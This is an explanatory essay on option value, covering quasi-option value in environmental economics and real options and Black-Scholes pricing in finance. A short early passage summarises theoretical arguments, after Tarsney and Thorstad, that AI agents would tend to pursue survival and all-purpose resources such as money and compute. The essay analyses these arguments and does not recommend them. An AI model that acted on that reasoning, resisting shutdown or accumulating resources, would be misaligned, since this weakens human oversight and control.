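# Option value and resource acquisition: the same idea in finance, environmental economics, biology and AI theory

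## Why keeping a choice open has value

Option value is the extra worth a course of action has because it leaves later choices open. A landowner who leaves a field empty can still plant it next year or sell it to a builder, while one who has sold it can do neither. Researchers in four fields studied option value, largely in separate literatures, and reached similar conclusions. Environmental economists showed that a decision to build on wild land should allow for what people may later learn about the land, and called this allowance quasi-option value. Financial economists began to value a firm's right to delay, expand or abandon a project much as traders value an option on a share, and called such rights real options. Biologists worked out when natural selection favours hoarding food for later use. Theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) argued that resources and open options would help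 a machine achieve almost any goal, and so count as convergent instrumental goals.

Some people conclude from this history that the idea must be easy to find, since so many researchers found it without each other's help, and that nobody could keep it from an AI system that reasons well. This matters to researchers who would like to keep certain knowledge out of AI systems. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed withholding research on AI safety and machine learning from models' training text. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that withholding the data for a skill delays learning it, and that better models need less data to regain it. How easily an AI system could rediscover option value depends on what there is to discover. The work in all four fields rests on two inequalities,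 each of which can be proved in a few lines.

### Expected value and decisions in stages

The expected value of an uncertain payoff is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 1/10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10. The payoffs can be sums of money or utilities, which are numbers that measure how much a person values each outcome. An average of utilities already allows for any dislike of risk. The mathematical case for keeping options open does not assume that people dislike risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) make this point about their own results in *Option Value*, a study of when to develop wild land.

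Decisions that come in stages are usually represented as a tree, as in Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* At some forks the person chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and each path ends in an outcome. The value of any point in the tree is found by working backwards from the outcomes, taking the average of the branches at a chance fork and the best branch at a choice fork. The order of the forks can create option value, because a person who chooses after a chance fork can pick the best branch for each result, while one who chooses before it can only pick the branch that is best on average.

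Suppose a person must take either A or B, and the world is in one of two states, each with probability ½. A yields 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and B yields 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. If the person has to choose now, either option has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If the person can learn the state first, they take A in state 1 and B in state 2, and so receive 10 every time. Choosing after learning the state is therefore worth 5 more than choosing now, and the person should be willing to give up anything less than 5 for the chance to wait.

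Waiting has value because the choice is irreversible, meaning the person cannot undo it later or can do so only at a high cost. If the person could take A today and swap it for B without charge after learning the state, taking A today would also be worth 10 and waiting would gain nothing.

The gain also depends on how uncertain the person is at the start. Let state 1 have probability p. Choosing now is worth 10 times the larger of p and 1 − p, and choosing after learning the state is worth 10, so the gain from waiting is 10 times the smaller of the two. That is 5 when p is 1/2 but only 1 when p is 0.9, because a person who is nearly sure of the state has little left to learn. Partial information brings part of the gain. With even odds and a forecast that is right three times in four, following the forecast is worth 7.5, which is 2.5 more than choosing now.

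### The two inequalities

Call the set of things a person can choose from a *menu*, and let v(x) be the value of item x. Suppose that every item on menu T is also on menu S. Then

max of v over S ≥ max of v over T.

Suppose menu S includes every item on menu T, and let t be the best item on T. Since t is also on S, the best item on S is at least as good as t. This result, called the *menu inequality*, means that a person who picks the best available item is never worse off for having more items to choose from.

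This result is weak on its own. If a person already knows how good every item is, extra items matter only when one of them beats everything on the old menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe such a person as the standard decision-maker of economics, who judges a menu by its best item and is therefore indifferent between a good menu and the same menu with worse items added. Yet people often value a combined menu above either of its parts. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proved that one can describe people with such preferences as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The example above has the same structure, with uncertainty about the world instead of tastes. A menu with only A or only B is worth 5, while a menu with both is worth 10, provided that the person learns the state before picking.

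The second inequality covers this case. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the uncertain payoffs of the available options, and let E stand for expected value. Then

E[max(X₁, X₂, …)] ≥ max(E[X₁], E[X₂], …).

In this *learning inequality*, the left side is the value of learning the state and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing first. To prove the inequality, take any option k. In every state the best payoff is at least as large as the payoff of option k, because option k is one of the candidates. The same is then true of the averages, so E[max(X₁, X₂, …)] is at least E[Xₖ]. This holds for every k, including the option with the highest expected value, whose expected value is the right side. The two sides are equal when the same option is best, or tied for best, in every state with positive probability. Otherwise the left side is strictly greater.

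Fisher and Hanemann obtain it from a more general fact, Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least its value at the average. Taking a maximum is a convex operation. A different route makes the learning inequality a special case of the menu inequality, if one treats whole plans as the items on the menu. A person who will learn the state before acting can choose among four plans:

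| Plan | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in both states | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B in both states | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who must act before learning can choose only the top two plans. Information adds plans without removing any, because anyone who receives it can ignore it. Tarsney makes the same point about free information in general.

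The learning inequality has also been rediscovered several times. Philosophers usually credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in a three-page note of 1967 that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lists earlier work. Frank Ramsey proved an analogous result in a two-page note that stayed in his papers until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave an independent proof in 1954. Not all of them worked in isolation. Hosiasson had spent a year at Cambridge and thanked a colleague there for showing her a different paper of Ramsey's, and Good acknowledged two textbooks of the 1960s.

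Good's theorem answers the question of why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. John Maynard Keynes raised the question in 1921 and called it "highly perplexing". The answer takes only half a page, but its length is a poor measure of its difficulty, because someone first had to see that the question was about the value of decisions, which is where the inequality applies. Two people did see this, though, within about ten years of Keynes's book.

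### From open choices to resources

Philosophers call what an agent wants for its own sake a final goal, and what it wants for the sake of something else an instrumental goal. Option value is a kind of instrumental value. For example, a traveller pays extra for a refundable ticket because the trip might be cancelled, and would buy the cheaper ticket if the trip were certain.

Resources keep choices open. Someone with 20 coins can buy everything that someone with 10 coins can buy, and more, so the menu inequality applies to their options. The learning inequality adds a reason to hold coins before knowing what to spend them on. Suppose that A and B each cost one coin, that the shop accepts no returns, and that it will still be open when the buyer learns the state. Then the coin is worth 10 today, while A and B are worth 5 each, because the coin's owner can still choose between them after learning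 the state.

Tarsney states the connection more generally. Each plan in a decision tree leads to a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and an agent's position determines which lotteries it can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, no expected-utility maximiser prefers the smaller set, and an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to pick the larger one. Survival is an example, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing.

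All-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power may enlarge the set of available lotteries so that the old set lies inside the new one with room on all sides. Every agent that cares at all which outcome occurs then strictly prefers the larger set. Starting from the agent's favourite lottery in the old set, moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more produces a better lottery. This lottery belongs to the new set because there was room on all sides of the old one.

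Tarsney acknowledges how much this idealises. No real resource helps with every end, and most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. A student who trains as a surgeon gains some options but loses others that training as a violinist would have provided. Neither career's menu of options contains the other's, so the menu inequality does not rank them.

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in a well-known definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the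 law. The inequalities are consistent with this because they compare a larger menu with a smaller one when getting the larger menu requires no sacrifice, and robbing a bank would require Thorstad to sacrifice something he values.

### When an open choice is worth nothing, or does harm

Keeping a choice open has no value if the person will learn nothing before making it. In the example, waiting without news still leaves the person at 5. The news must also be able to change the decision. If A were worth 10 in both states, the person would choose A either way, so knowing the state would not help.

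Choosing today is sometimes better than waiting. If whoever chooses today receives a bonus of 6, choosing today is worth 11 and waiting is worth 10. Storage costs, spoilage and the risk that a rival acts first also favour choosing today. Waiting is also pointless when the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann base their argument on the assumption that what people learn about wild land does not depend on developing it. They defend the assumption for cases such as a plant's medicinal value, which researchers can discover by studying the plant without developing the land. The assumption fails for a mine whose ore nobody can judge without digging, and a first shaft may be worth sinking for the information it provides.

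In these cases, an extra option at worst wastes whatever was given up to get it. Sometimes, though, a person does better with fewer options or less information, even when more would be free. Both inequalities still hold mathematically, but they assume that each option has a fixed value, regardless of the other options available or what the chooser knows.

Free information can make an option less valuable. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography for its suspense. After reading a free plot summary, the reader would rather have the biography. In another case, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever of two boxes she predicts a person will take when nothing favours either. Without further information, the person can choose a box and expect to get the dollar. If the person first reads a note that names the right box with 90% reliability,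 and judges each act by what it would cause, they will follow the note and expect 90 cents. The theorem doesn't account for this because, without the note, the location of the money matches the person's own inclination.

Temptation is another reason to prefer a short menu. Gul and Pesendorfer consider someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that a hamburger will be tempting by noon. In their model each dish has a value u, as judged in the morning, and a temptation v. The person picks the dish with the highest u + v, and the menu is worth that sum minus the largest v on the menu. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. With both on the menu, the person still eats the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7.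 Gul and Pesendorfer call the lost 3 the cost of self-control, and the person can avoid it by booking a table at a vegetarian restaurant in the morning.

The broadest exception arises when other people respond to the options a person has. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the ability to give way is often a weakness in a negotiation, and that a negotiator can gain by destroying it. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer just says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse. A seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price,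 which leaves the buyer with a gain of $4,000. The buyer benefits from making one of his own options worse because the seller's decision depends on what the buyer would do.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, though he had not read the book itself. The buyer's commitment works only if the seller sees and understands it. Otherwise it is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility". It must also be hard to cancel, or the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The seller can also bind himself. If the buyer commits to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller, not yet knowing this, commits to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

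## Option value in environmental economics

Economists trace the idea in their field to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor is willing to pay. Weisbrod argued that closing the park could be inefficient even if this revenue did not cover its costs, because some people who are not visiting now value the chance to come one day, and the owner has no way to charge them for it. Their willingness to pay should count, he argued, even if they never come. If it would cover the shortfall, a public subsidy may be worthwhile. His other examples were hospitals and city transit, which people also like to have nearby in case they need them.

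Almost any good has some option value. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reviewed the debate over the concept and named four conditions under which this value is large: people are unsure whether they will want the good, they cannot store it, it has no close substitute, and its supply is expensive to restart once stopped. A sequoia grove, unlike bread, meets all four conditions.

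### The dispute over its sign

Economists already measured a park's worth to its visitors by consumer surplus, the most a visitor would pay for the visit minus what they do pay. An analyst who doesn't know who will visit can take its expected value. Millard Long, replying to Weisbrod in 1967, called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", and warned against counting the same benefit twice. Cotton Lindsay thought option value was a separate benefit, more like an insurance premium.

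Later writers defined option value more narrowly, as the option price minus the expected consumer surplus. The *option price* is the most a person would pay, before knowing whether they will want to visit, for the right to visit later at a set price. Option value in this sense depends on how people feel about risk, because the payment is certain and the benefit is not. In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued that it is always positive for people who dislike risk. Derek Byerlee had just concluded that it could be negative, and in 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that it can take either sign. Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, traced the conflict to two strong assumptions that Cicchetti and Freeman had made and Schmalensee had not.

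A hospital and a park can illustrate the two signs of option value. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth, including the value of health and holidays, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. In good health they have 100. They have an even chance of falling ill, which would leave them with 36 if the town has no hospital and 100 if it does. The hospital is worth 64 to them if they fall ill and nothing otherwise, so the expected surplus is 32. Without the hospital, their expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. With it, they have 100 minus the fee whether or not they fall ill, so a fee of 36 leaves them with the same utility, √64 = 8. The option price is therefore 36, and option value is 36 − 32 = +4.

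Suppose the same person starts from 36 and has an even chance of wanting to visit a park, in which case a visit would raise the 36 to 100. The expected surplus is again 32, but the most they would pay in advance is about 24.9, so option value is about −7.1. The hospital helps when the person would otherwise be badly off, as insurance does. Paying for the park option is more like buying a lottery ticket, because the park makes a good outcome better and the person must pay the fee in the poorer outcome too.

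Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, explains in general terms why the sign of option value is ambiguous. The sign depends on how much an extra unit of income is worth when the person wants the good compared with when they don't, and it is indeterminate if their tastes differ between the two cases. Richard Bishop avoided the problem by assuming that people are sure they will want the good but unsure whether it will be available. That gave a definite sign, but Freeman showed that Bishop had studied only one case of uncertain supply and that the sign is ambiguous in the others.

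If preservation always had a positive option value, a preservation project that passed a test based on expected surplus would certainly pass the full test, which includes option value, so there would be no need to estimate it. But the sign is ambiguous, and including option value can favour either preservation or development. Reiling and Anderson point out that people might also pay for an option on a dam's output, and Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, note that leaving a river wild can expose people to floods or power failures.

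Economists also disagreed about whether a government should care about this kind of risk at all. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that the cost of bearing a public project's risk is close to zero when many people share it. A government that accepts this would ignore the premium that individuals pay to avoid risk, and with it Weisbrod's option value. Schmalensee objected that the benefits of public projects often go to a small part of the population, who cannot spread the risk so thinly. Reiling and Anderson were inclined to leave option value out of cost-benefit studies because they doubted that anyone could measure it or even determine its sign.

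### The valley and quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, gave a reason for caution that depends on what people may learn while they wait and applies even to a risk-neutral government. Arrow and Fisher called the resulting value quasi-option value, and Henry described an irreversibility effect.

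The argument applies only when one choice is harder to undo than the other. Fisher and Krutilla use the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as an example. Congress could repeal the law that protects them and allow a power company to tap the hot water underground. If the company tapped the water first, the falling pressure would eventually stop the eruptions, and no later law could restart them.

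In a simple example, a planner can develop a valley now, develop it next period or leave it wild. Development is permanent and its benefits are known. The benefits of a wild valley next period depend on whether its plants turn out to be useful, which has a probability of ½. The example leaves out discounting.

| State of the valley | Benefit now | Next period, plants useful | Next period, plants useless |
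|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wild | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Fisher and Krutilla compare a planner who will learn nothing before the next period with one who will learn everything, using notation that Michael Hanemann introduced. Let d be 1 if the planner develops the valley now and 0 if not. The benefit now is B₁(d). Next period's benefit is B₂(1, θ) from a developed valley and B₂(0, θ) from a wild one, where θ is the unknown usefulness of the plants. The total expected benefit is V\*(d) without learning and V̂(d) with learning.

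Developing now is worth the same to both planners, because there is nothing left to decide when the news arrives:

V\*(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] = 10 + 10 = 20.

A planner who preserves the valley now and learns nothing still has a choice next period, but has to make it on the averages:

V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} = 6 + max{10, 10} = 16.

A planner who preserves the valley now and learns θ can keep it wild if the plants are useful and develop it if they are not:

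V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] = 6 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 21.

Without learning, the planner should develop now, since 20 is more than 16. With learning, the planner should preserve, since 21 is more than 20. Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a valley still wild:

QOV = V̂(0) − V\*(0) = 21 − 16 = 5.

It can never be negative, because V̂(0) and V\*(0) differ only in whether the maximum is taken before or after the average, and by the learning inequality the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

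Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines the simple option value as the gain from being able to develop next period without any news. In the valley it is zero, because a planner without news expects 10 next period from either choice. The 5 therefore does not come from the ability to develop later alone.

Arrow and Fisher derived the same quantity as a correction for a planner who overlooks learning. This planner values preservation at 16 and development at 20, and so develops. A subsidy of 5 for preservation, or a tax of 5 on development, would correct the comparison and put preservation ahead by 1. The correction belongs only in an analysis that overlooks learning. An analyst who already values waiting at 21 would count the gain from learning twice by adding 5.

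Developing now can be the better choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If development yielded 12 in the first period instead of 10, developing now would be worth 22 and waiting 21, so the planner should develop, even though learning would still add 5 to the value of a wild valley. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving, V̂(0) − V̂(1), in a paper concluding that quasi-option value could be negative. The net benefit can be negative, and in the altered valley it is 21 − 22 = −1.

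### How it relates to the value of information

Decision theorists had long measured the value of information as the most a person should pay to learn something before choosing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information but is bounded by it. In the original valley, the planner's best total is 20 without learning and 21 with it. The value of information is therefore 1, and the planner should pay at most that for a study of the plants.

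Quasi-option value is higher than the value of information here because it is calculated as if the valley will be preserved with or without news, although a planner without news would have developed it. The two are equal when preserving is the better choice either way. If the wild valley yielded 11 now, for example, preserving it would be worth 21 without news and 26 with it, so both quantities would be 5. When developing now is better either way, as in the valley where it yields 12, the value of information is zero but quasi-option value is still 5. So when the choice is all-or-nothing, the value of information is never more than quasi-option value.

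In their 1989 study, Fisher and Hanemann calculated quasi-option value for a partly real case. In the 1970s, searchers in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. A perennial crop bred from it could save farmers the cost of replanting. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, but preservation still had a quasi-option value of $328 million. Developing the land now would be right only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

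Estimates for real decisions are scarce. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but this mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Jay Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation that respondents implicitly wanted for committing to the clean-up at once, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of their average willingness to pay. The figure is rough because the sample was small, but the survey shows that the prospect of learning more can count against an environmental improvement when the improvement is itself the commitment.

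### Learning by developing

In 1984 Freeman, and separately Jon Miller and Frank Lad, pointed out that the result for the valley can fail when only development provides the new information. Fisher and Hanemann accept this for oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to get that information. But they think such cases are less common, because the main uncertainty is usually about the benefits of preservation.

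Even when the planner can learn only by developing, the best choice depends on how much development that takes. Suppose that developing a fraction f of the valley reveals whether the plants are useful, and that benefits are proportional to area. The developed part yields 10f in each period. The rest yields 6(1 − f) now and, on average, 15(1 − f) next period, when the planner can decide what to do with it knowing whether the plants are useful. The total over both periods is 21 − f. If a hundredth of the valley is enough, the planner does best to develop only that hundredth at first, which is worth 20.99, compared with 20 for developing everything and 16 for preserving everything without learning about the plants.

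### When learning calls for more development

When benefits are proportional to area and new information arrives regardless of what the planner does, the best first step is to develop either the whole valley or none of it. In many real cases benefits are not proportional to area, because the first hectares of a reserve may matter more than the last. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing once the planner can choose any level of development, including the conclusion that the prospect of learning guarantees that the planner should develop less at the start.

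Fisher and Krutilla restore the guarantee for an area that divides into parts, assuming that each part's benefits are proportional and do not depend on what happens to the others. The planner ranks the parts by their suitability for development and develops them in that order until the next part is not worth developing. A planner who expects to learn more later stops at the same point or earlier. Fisher and Krutilla admit that independence is the less plausible of the two assumptions.

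Suppose two acres are still wild. Next year one of two medicinal plants, A or B, will prove effective, with equal odds. Growing the effective plant on one acre will yield 20, and a second acre of it will add nothing. Developing an acre yields 6 if done now and nothing if done next year. A planner who will not know which plant works before planting must grow both to be sure of the 20.

| Acres kept wild | Total without learning | Total with learning |
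|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 20 + 6 = 26 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 |

The planner should keep both acres if no new information will arrive, but should keep only one and develop the other now if it will. Here the prospect of better information leads to more irreversible development, because the planner no longer needs the second acre as a safeguard against ignorance.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expected learning need not reduce early irreversible investment, and gave a sufficient condition for when it does. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, applies this condition to natural resources. If the value of keeping a little more of the resource is a convex function of the planner's beliefs, the prospect of better information favours keeping more. This is because better information spreads out the beliefs the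 planner might later hold, which raises the average of a convex function.

Both examples fit this account. In the valley, let p be the probability that the plants are useful. Next period, the extra value of a wild valley over a developed one is the larger of 20p − 10 and zero. At even odds this is zero. After the news it is either 10 or zero, which averages 5, the quasi-option value. In the two-acre case, let p be the probability that A is the effective plant. The second acre is then worth 20 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is 10 at even odds and zero once the planner knows the answer. Learning lowers the second acre's average value because this function peaks at even odds, whereas the valley's bends upwards there.

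Graham-Tomasi proves that the condition holds for a broad class of problems, in which a planner draws down a forest, a fuel deposit or a fish stock and the total benefit is the sum of the benefits from the remaining stock, cumulative use and the current harvest. Even in these problems, learning changes the first decision only if some possible news would make the planner wish they had used less and other news would not. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It holds if information is more valuable to a planner who has kept more flexibility. The opposite is true in the two-acre case, where learning adds 10 for a planner who has kept one acre and nothing for one who has kept both. The effect also fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

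### Climate policy

In the valley, only development is irreversible, so leaving the land undeveloped keeps options open. In climate policy, both waiting and acting have effects that are hard to reverse, and the OECD chapter describes both. Greenhouse gases, once emitted, cause warming that later decisions cannot simply cancel. Investment in equipment for cutting emissions is also hard to reverse, since the owner may be unable to sell the equipment or use it for anything else. People who want to postpone action argue that climate science is advancing and that money spent too early is lost, but warming and its damage increase while governments wait.

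A simplified case shows how the two losses compare. A government can buy equipment for 10 now or wait until the next period, when it will know whether warming is severe or mild. Each outcome has a probability of ½, and the equipment is necessary if warming is severe but useless if it is mild. Waiting saves the 10 if warming is mild, but if it is severe, the government still has to buy the equipment and also suffers damage D from the emissions in the meantime. The expected cost of waiting is therefore ½ × (10 + D), so waiting is better than buying now only if D is less than 10. The better choice depends on the size and probability of each loss, and irreversibility by itself does not favour either one.

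These quantities are much harder to estimate for the real climate. The OECD chapter notes that nobody has a good idea of the probabilities of the worst outcomes, though waiting may also bring information about those. Fisher and Krutilla observed in 1983 that nobody can divide the atmosphere into parts and experiment on one of them. They rejected the idea that burning more fossil fuel was worthwhile for learning its effects, because physicists might work those out from basic principles. They were also concerned about delays between a cause and its visible effect. Refrigerator gases, for example, mostly escape some time after the appliance is scrapped, and skin cancers caused by a thinner ozone layer take longer still to appear. A government that waits to see such harm has by then committed itself to more of it, so D is larger than the damage visible at the time.

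## Real options in finance

A planner who leaves a valley wild keeps the right to develop it later. Traders buy and sell similar rights over company shares. A *call option* gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, the *exercise price*. The holder can use a European option only on its last day, but an American option at any time until then. If the share trades at S on the last day and the exercise price is K, the option is worth S − K or zero, whichever is larger, because the holder need not buy at a loss.

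An option is worth more when the share price is more volatile. Suppose the exercise price is 100 and the share will end the year at 110 or 90, with even odds. The option then pays 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If the share will end at 130 or 70 instead, its average price is still 100, but the option pays 30 or nothing, which averages 15. The wider spread increases the holder's possible gain without increasing the possible loss. Someone who had promised to buy the share at 100 would expect to gain nothing in either case. This is another example of the learning inequality, and the gap between its two sides widens as the possible prices spread out.

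### Pricing an option by copying it

An option's average payoff is not enough to set its price, because a buyer who dislikes risk might pay less than 15 for the second option, and buyers who disagree about the odds will disagree about the average. Louis Bachelier proposed a formula for option prices in 1900, but a way to price an option without knowing anyone's attitude to risk or forecasts was not published until 1973, by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, and by Robert Merton. Their method uses shares and borrowed money to build a copy of the option.

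A trader can copy the payoff of the option on the share that will end at 130 or 70. The trader buys half a share for 50, using 15 of their own money and an interest-free loan of 35. If the share rises, the half share is worth 65, which leaves 30 after the trader repays the loan. If the share falls, the half share is worth 35, which just covers the loan. The trader ends up with 30 or nothing, exactly as the option's holder does, so the option should also cost 15. If it sold for 18, anyone could sell the option, buy the copy for 15 and keep 3 without risk.

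This calculation does not use the probability that the share will rise. If everyone came to believe that this probability was 70%, the option's average payoff would be 21, but the copy would still cost 15 as long as the share traded at 100. Optimism about the share affects the option's price only by changing the share's price.

Real share prices move many times before an option expires, so the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares in the copy. Black and Scholes assumed that people can trade continuously and at no cost, and that the share price follows a *geometric Brownian motion*, a random path whose proportional changes are independent of one another and have a constant spread. For a European call on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

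C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share price today, T is the time in years until the option expires, r is the interest rate on a riskless loan, and σ is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the share's yearly percentage change. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The copy holds N(d₁) shares, and the second term is the amount borrowed to buy them. If S and K are both 100, the option expires in one year and the interest rate is 4%, the option costs about 9.9 at 20% volatility and about 17.6 at 40%.

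Merton showed that in the limit of continuous trading the same method copies the payoff of any derivative contract, according to the University of Macau's *2014 HD Citation Prof. Robert C. Merton* (2016). He also derived explicit formulas for calls and puts (options to sell) in *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973). Fifty years later, Neuberger argues in *The Black-Scholes paper* that exact copying was the real contribution, and that it works whenever the future variability of the price path is known, regardless of the probabilities. Black, Scholes and Merton added to the learning inequality an exact figure that people with different tastes and forecasts could agree on.

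The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* says the formula succeeded partly because its inputs are easy to observe or estimate. Another reason was its flexibility, since researchers soon noticed that many economic decisions could also be treated as options.

### A firm's future projects as options

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, divided a firm's market value into the value of the assets it already has and the value of its opportunities to invest later, which it can decline if they turn out badly. Myers treated each opportunity as a call option on a real asset, with the cost of the investment as its exercise price. The published version (1977) introduced the name "real options". Myers thought the distinction between the two parts was a matter of degree, because even an existing factory is worth little unless its owner keeps paying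 for maintenance, materials and advertising, and the owner can stop paying.

Myers was mainly interested in how debt can lower the value of a firm's options by giving shareholders a reason not to use them. Suppose a firm's only asset is the opportunity to spend 100 next year on a project that will then be worth 120, and the firm owes 30, due after the deadline for investing. The shareholders would put in 100 and receive 120 − 30 = 90, so they would let the opportunity lapse, although the project would have created a gain of 20. If the debt fell due before the deadline, the creditors could take over the firm and make the investment themselves. Lenders might try to prevent the loss with a contract that obliges the firm to accept every worthwhile project, but Myers doubted that anyone could enforce it, because the main evidence of a project's value is usually the managers' own estimate.

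Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple example of a real option. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with even odds, and stay there. Interest is 10%. Under the *net present value* rule taught in business schools, the firm discounts the expected income to today, subtracts the cost, and invests if the result is positive. The expected price is $100 in every year, so the income is worth $1,100 today, the net present value is $300, and the rule favours building.

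But the firm can wait a year and build only if the price rises. If it does, the factory will be worth $1,650, which is $850 more than it costs. Given the even odds of a rise and a year's interest at 10%, waiting is worth ½ × 850/1.1 = $386 today, $86 more than building now. Pindyck counts the $386 as a cost of building now, because a firm that builds gives up the option to wait. The full cost is then $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory would be worth if built now.

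Copying gives the same value for the right to build, $386. A firm that holds this right and has also sold 8.5 borrowed widgets will owe a net $425 next year whether the price rises or falls. Because this position carries no risk, it must earn the riskless 10%, and the right must be worth $386 for it to do so. The firm could remove its price risk by selling its widgets in advance on a futures market, but this would not change the decision, because building now would still be worth only $300.

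The $86 is the value of being able to postpone the decision while learning about the price. It resembles quasi-option value, and economists have disagreed about whether the two are the same quantity.

### The rule for when to invest

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986), McDonald and Siegel solved the problem for a project whose value never stops changing. A firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost I at any time for a project worth V. The value V follows a geometric Brownian motion, like a share price in the Black-Scholes model. The firm knows the project's current value but not its future value. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made the solution widely known in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

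The firm should choose a threshold C and invest when V first reaches it. The investment then brings a gain of C − I. A promise to pay 1 at that moment is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is a number greater than 1, so the opportunity as a whole is worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

Raising the threshold makes the gain larger, but the firm will probably wait longer for it and may never receive it. Suppose β is 2, and the project costs 100 and is worth 100 now.

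| Threshold C | Gain on investing | Value today of 1 paid then | Value of the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.444 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.111 | 22.2 |

The best threshold here is 200. In general, setting the derivative with respect to C equal to zero gives the rule that the firm should invest once V reaches

V\* = β/(β − 1) × I,

where

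β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

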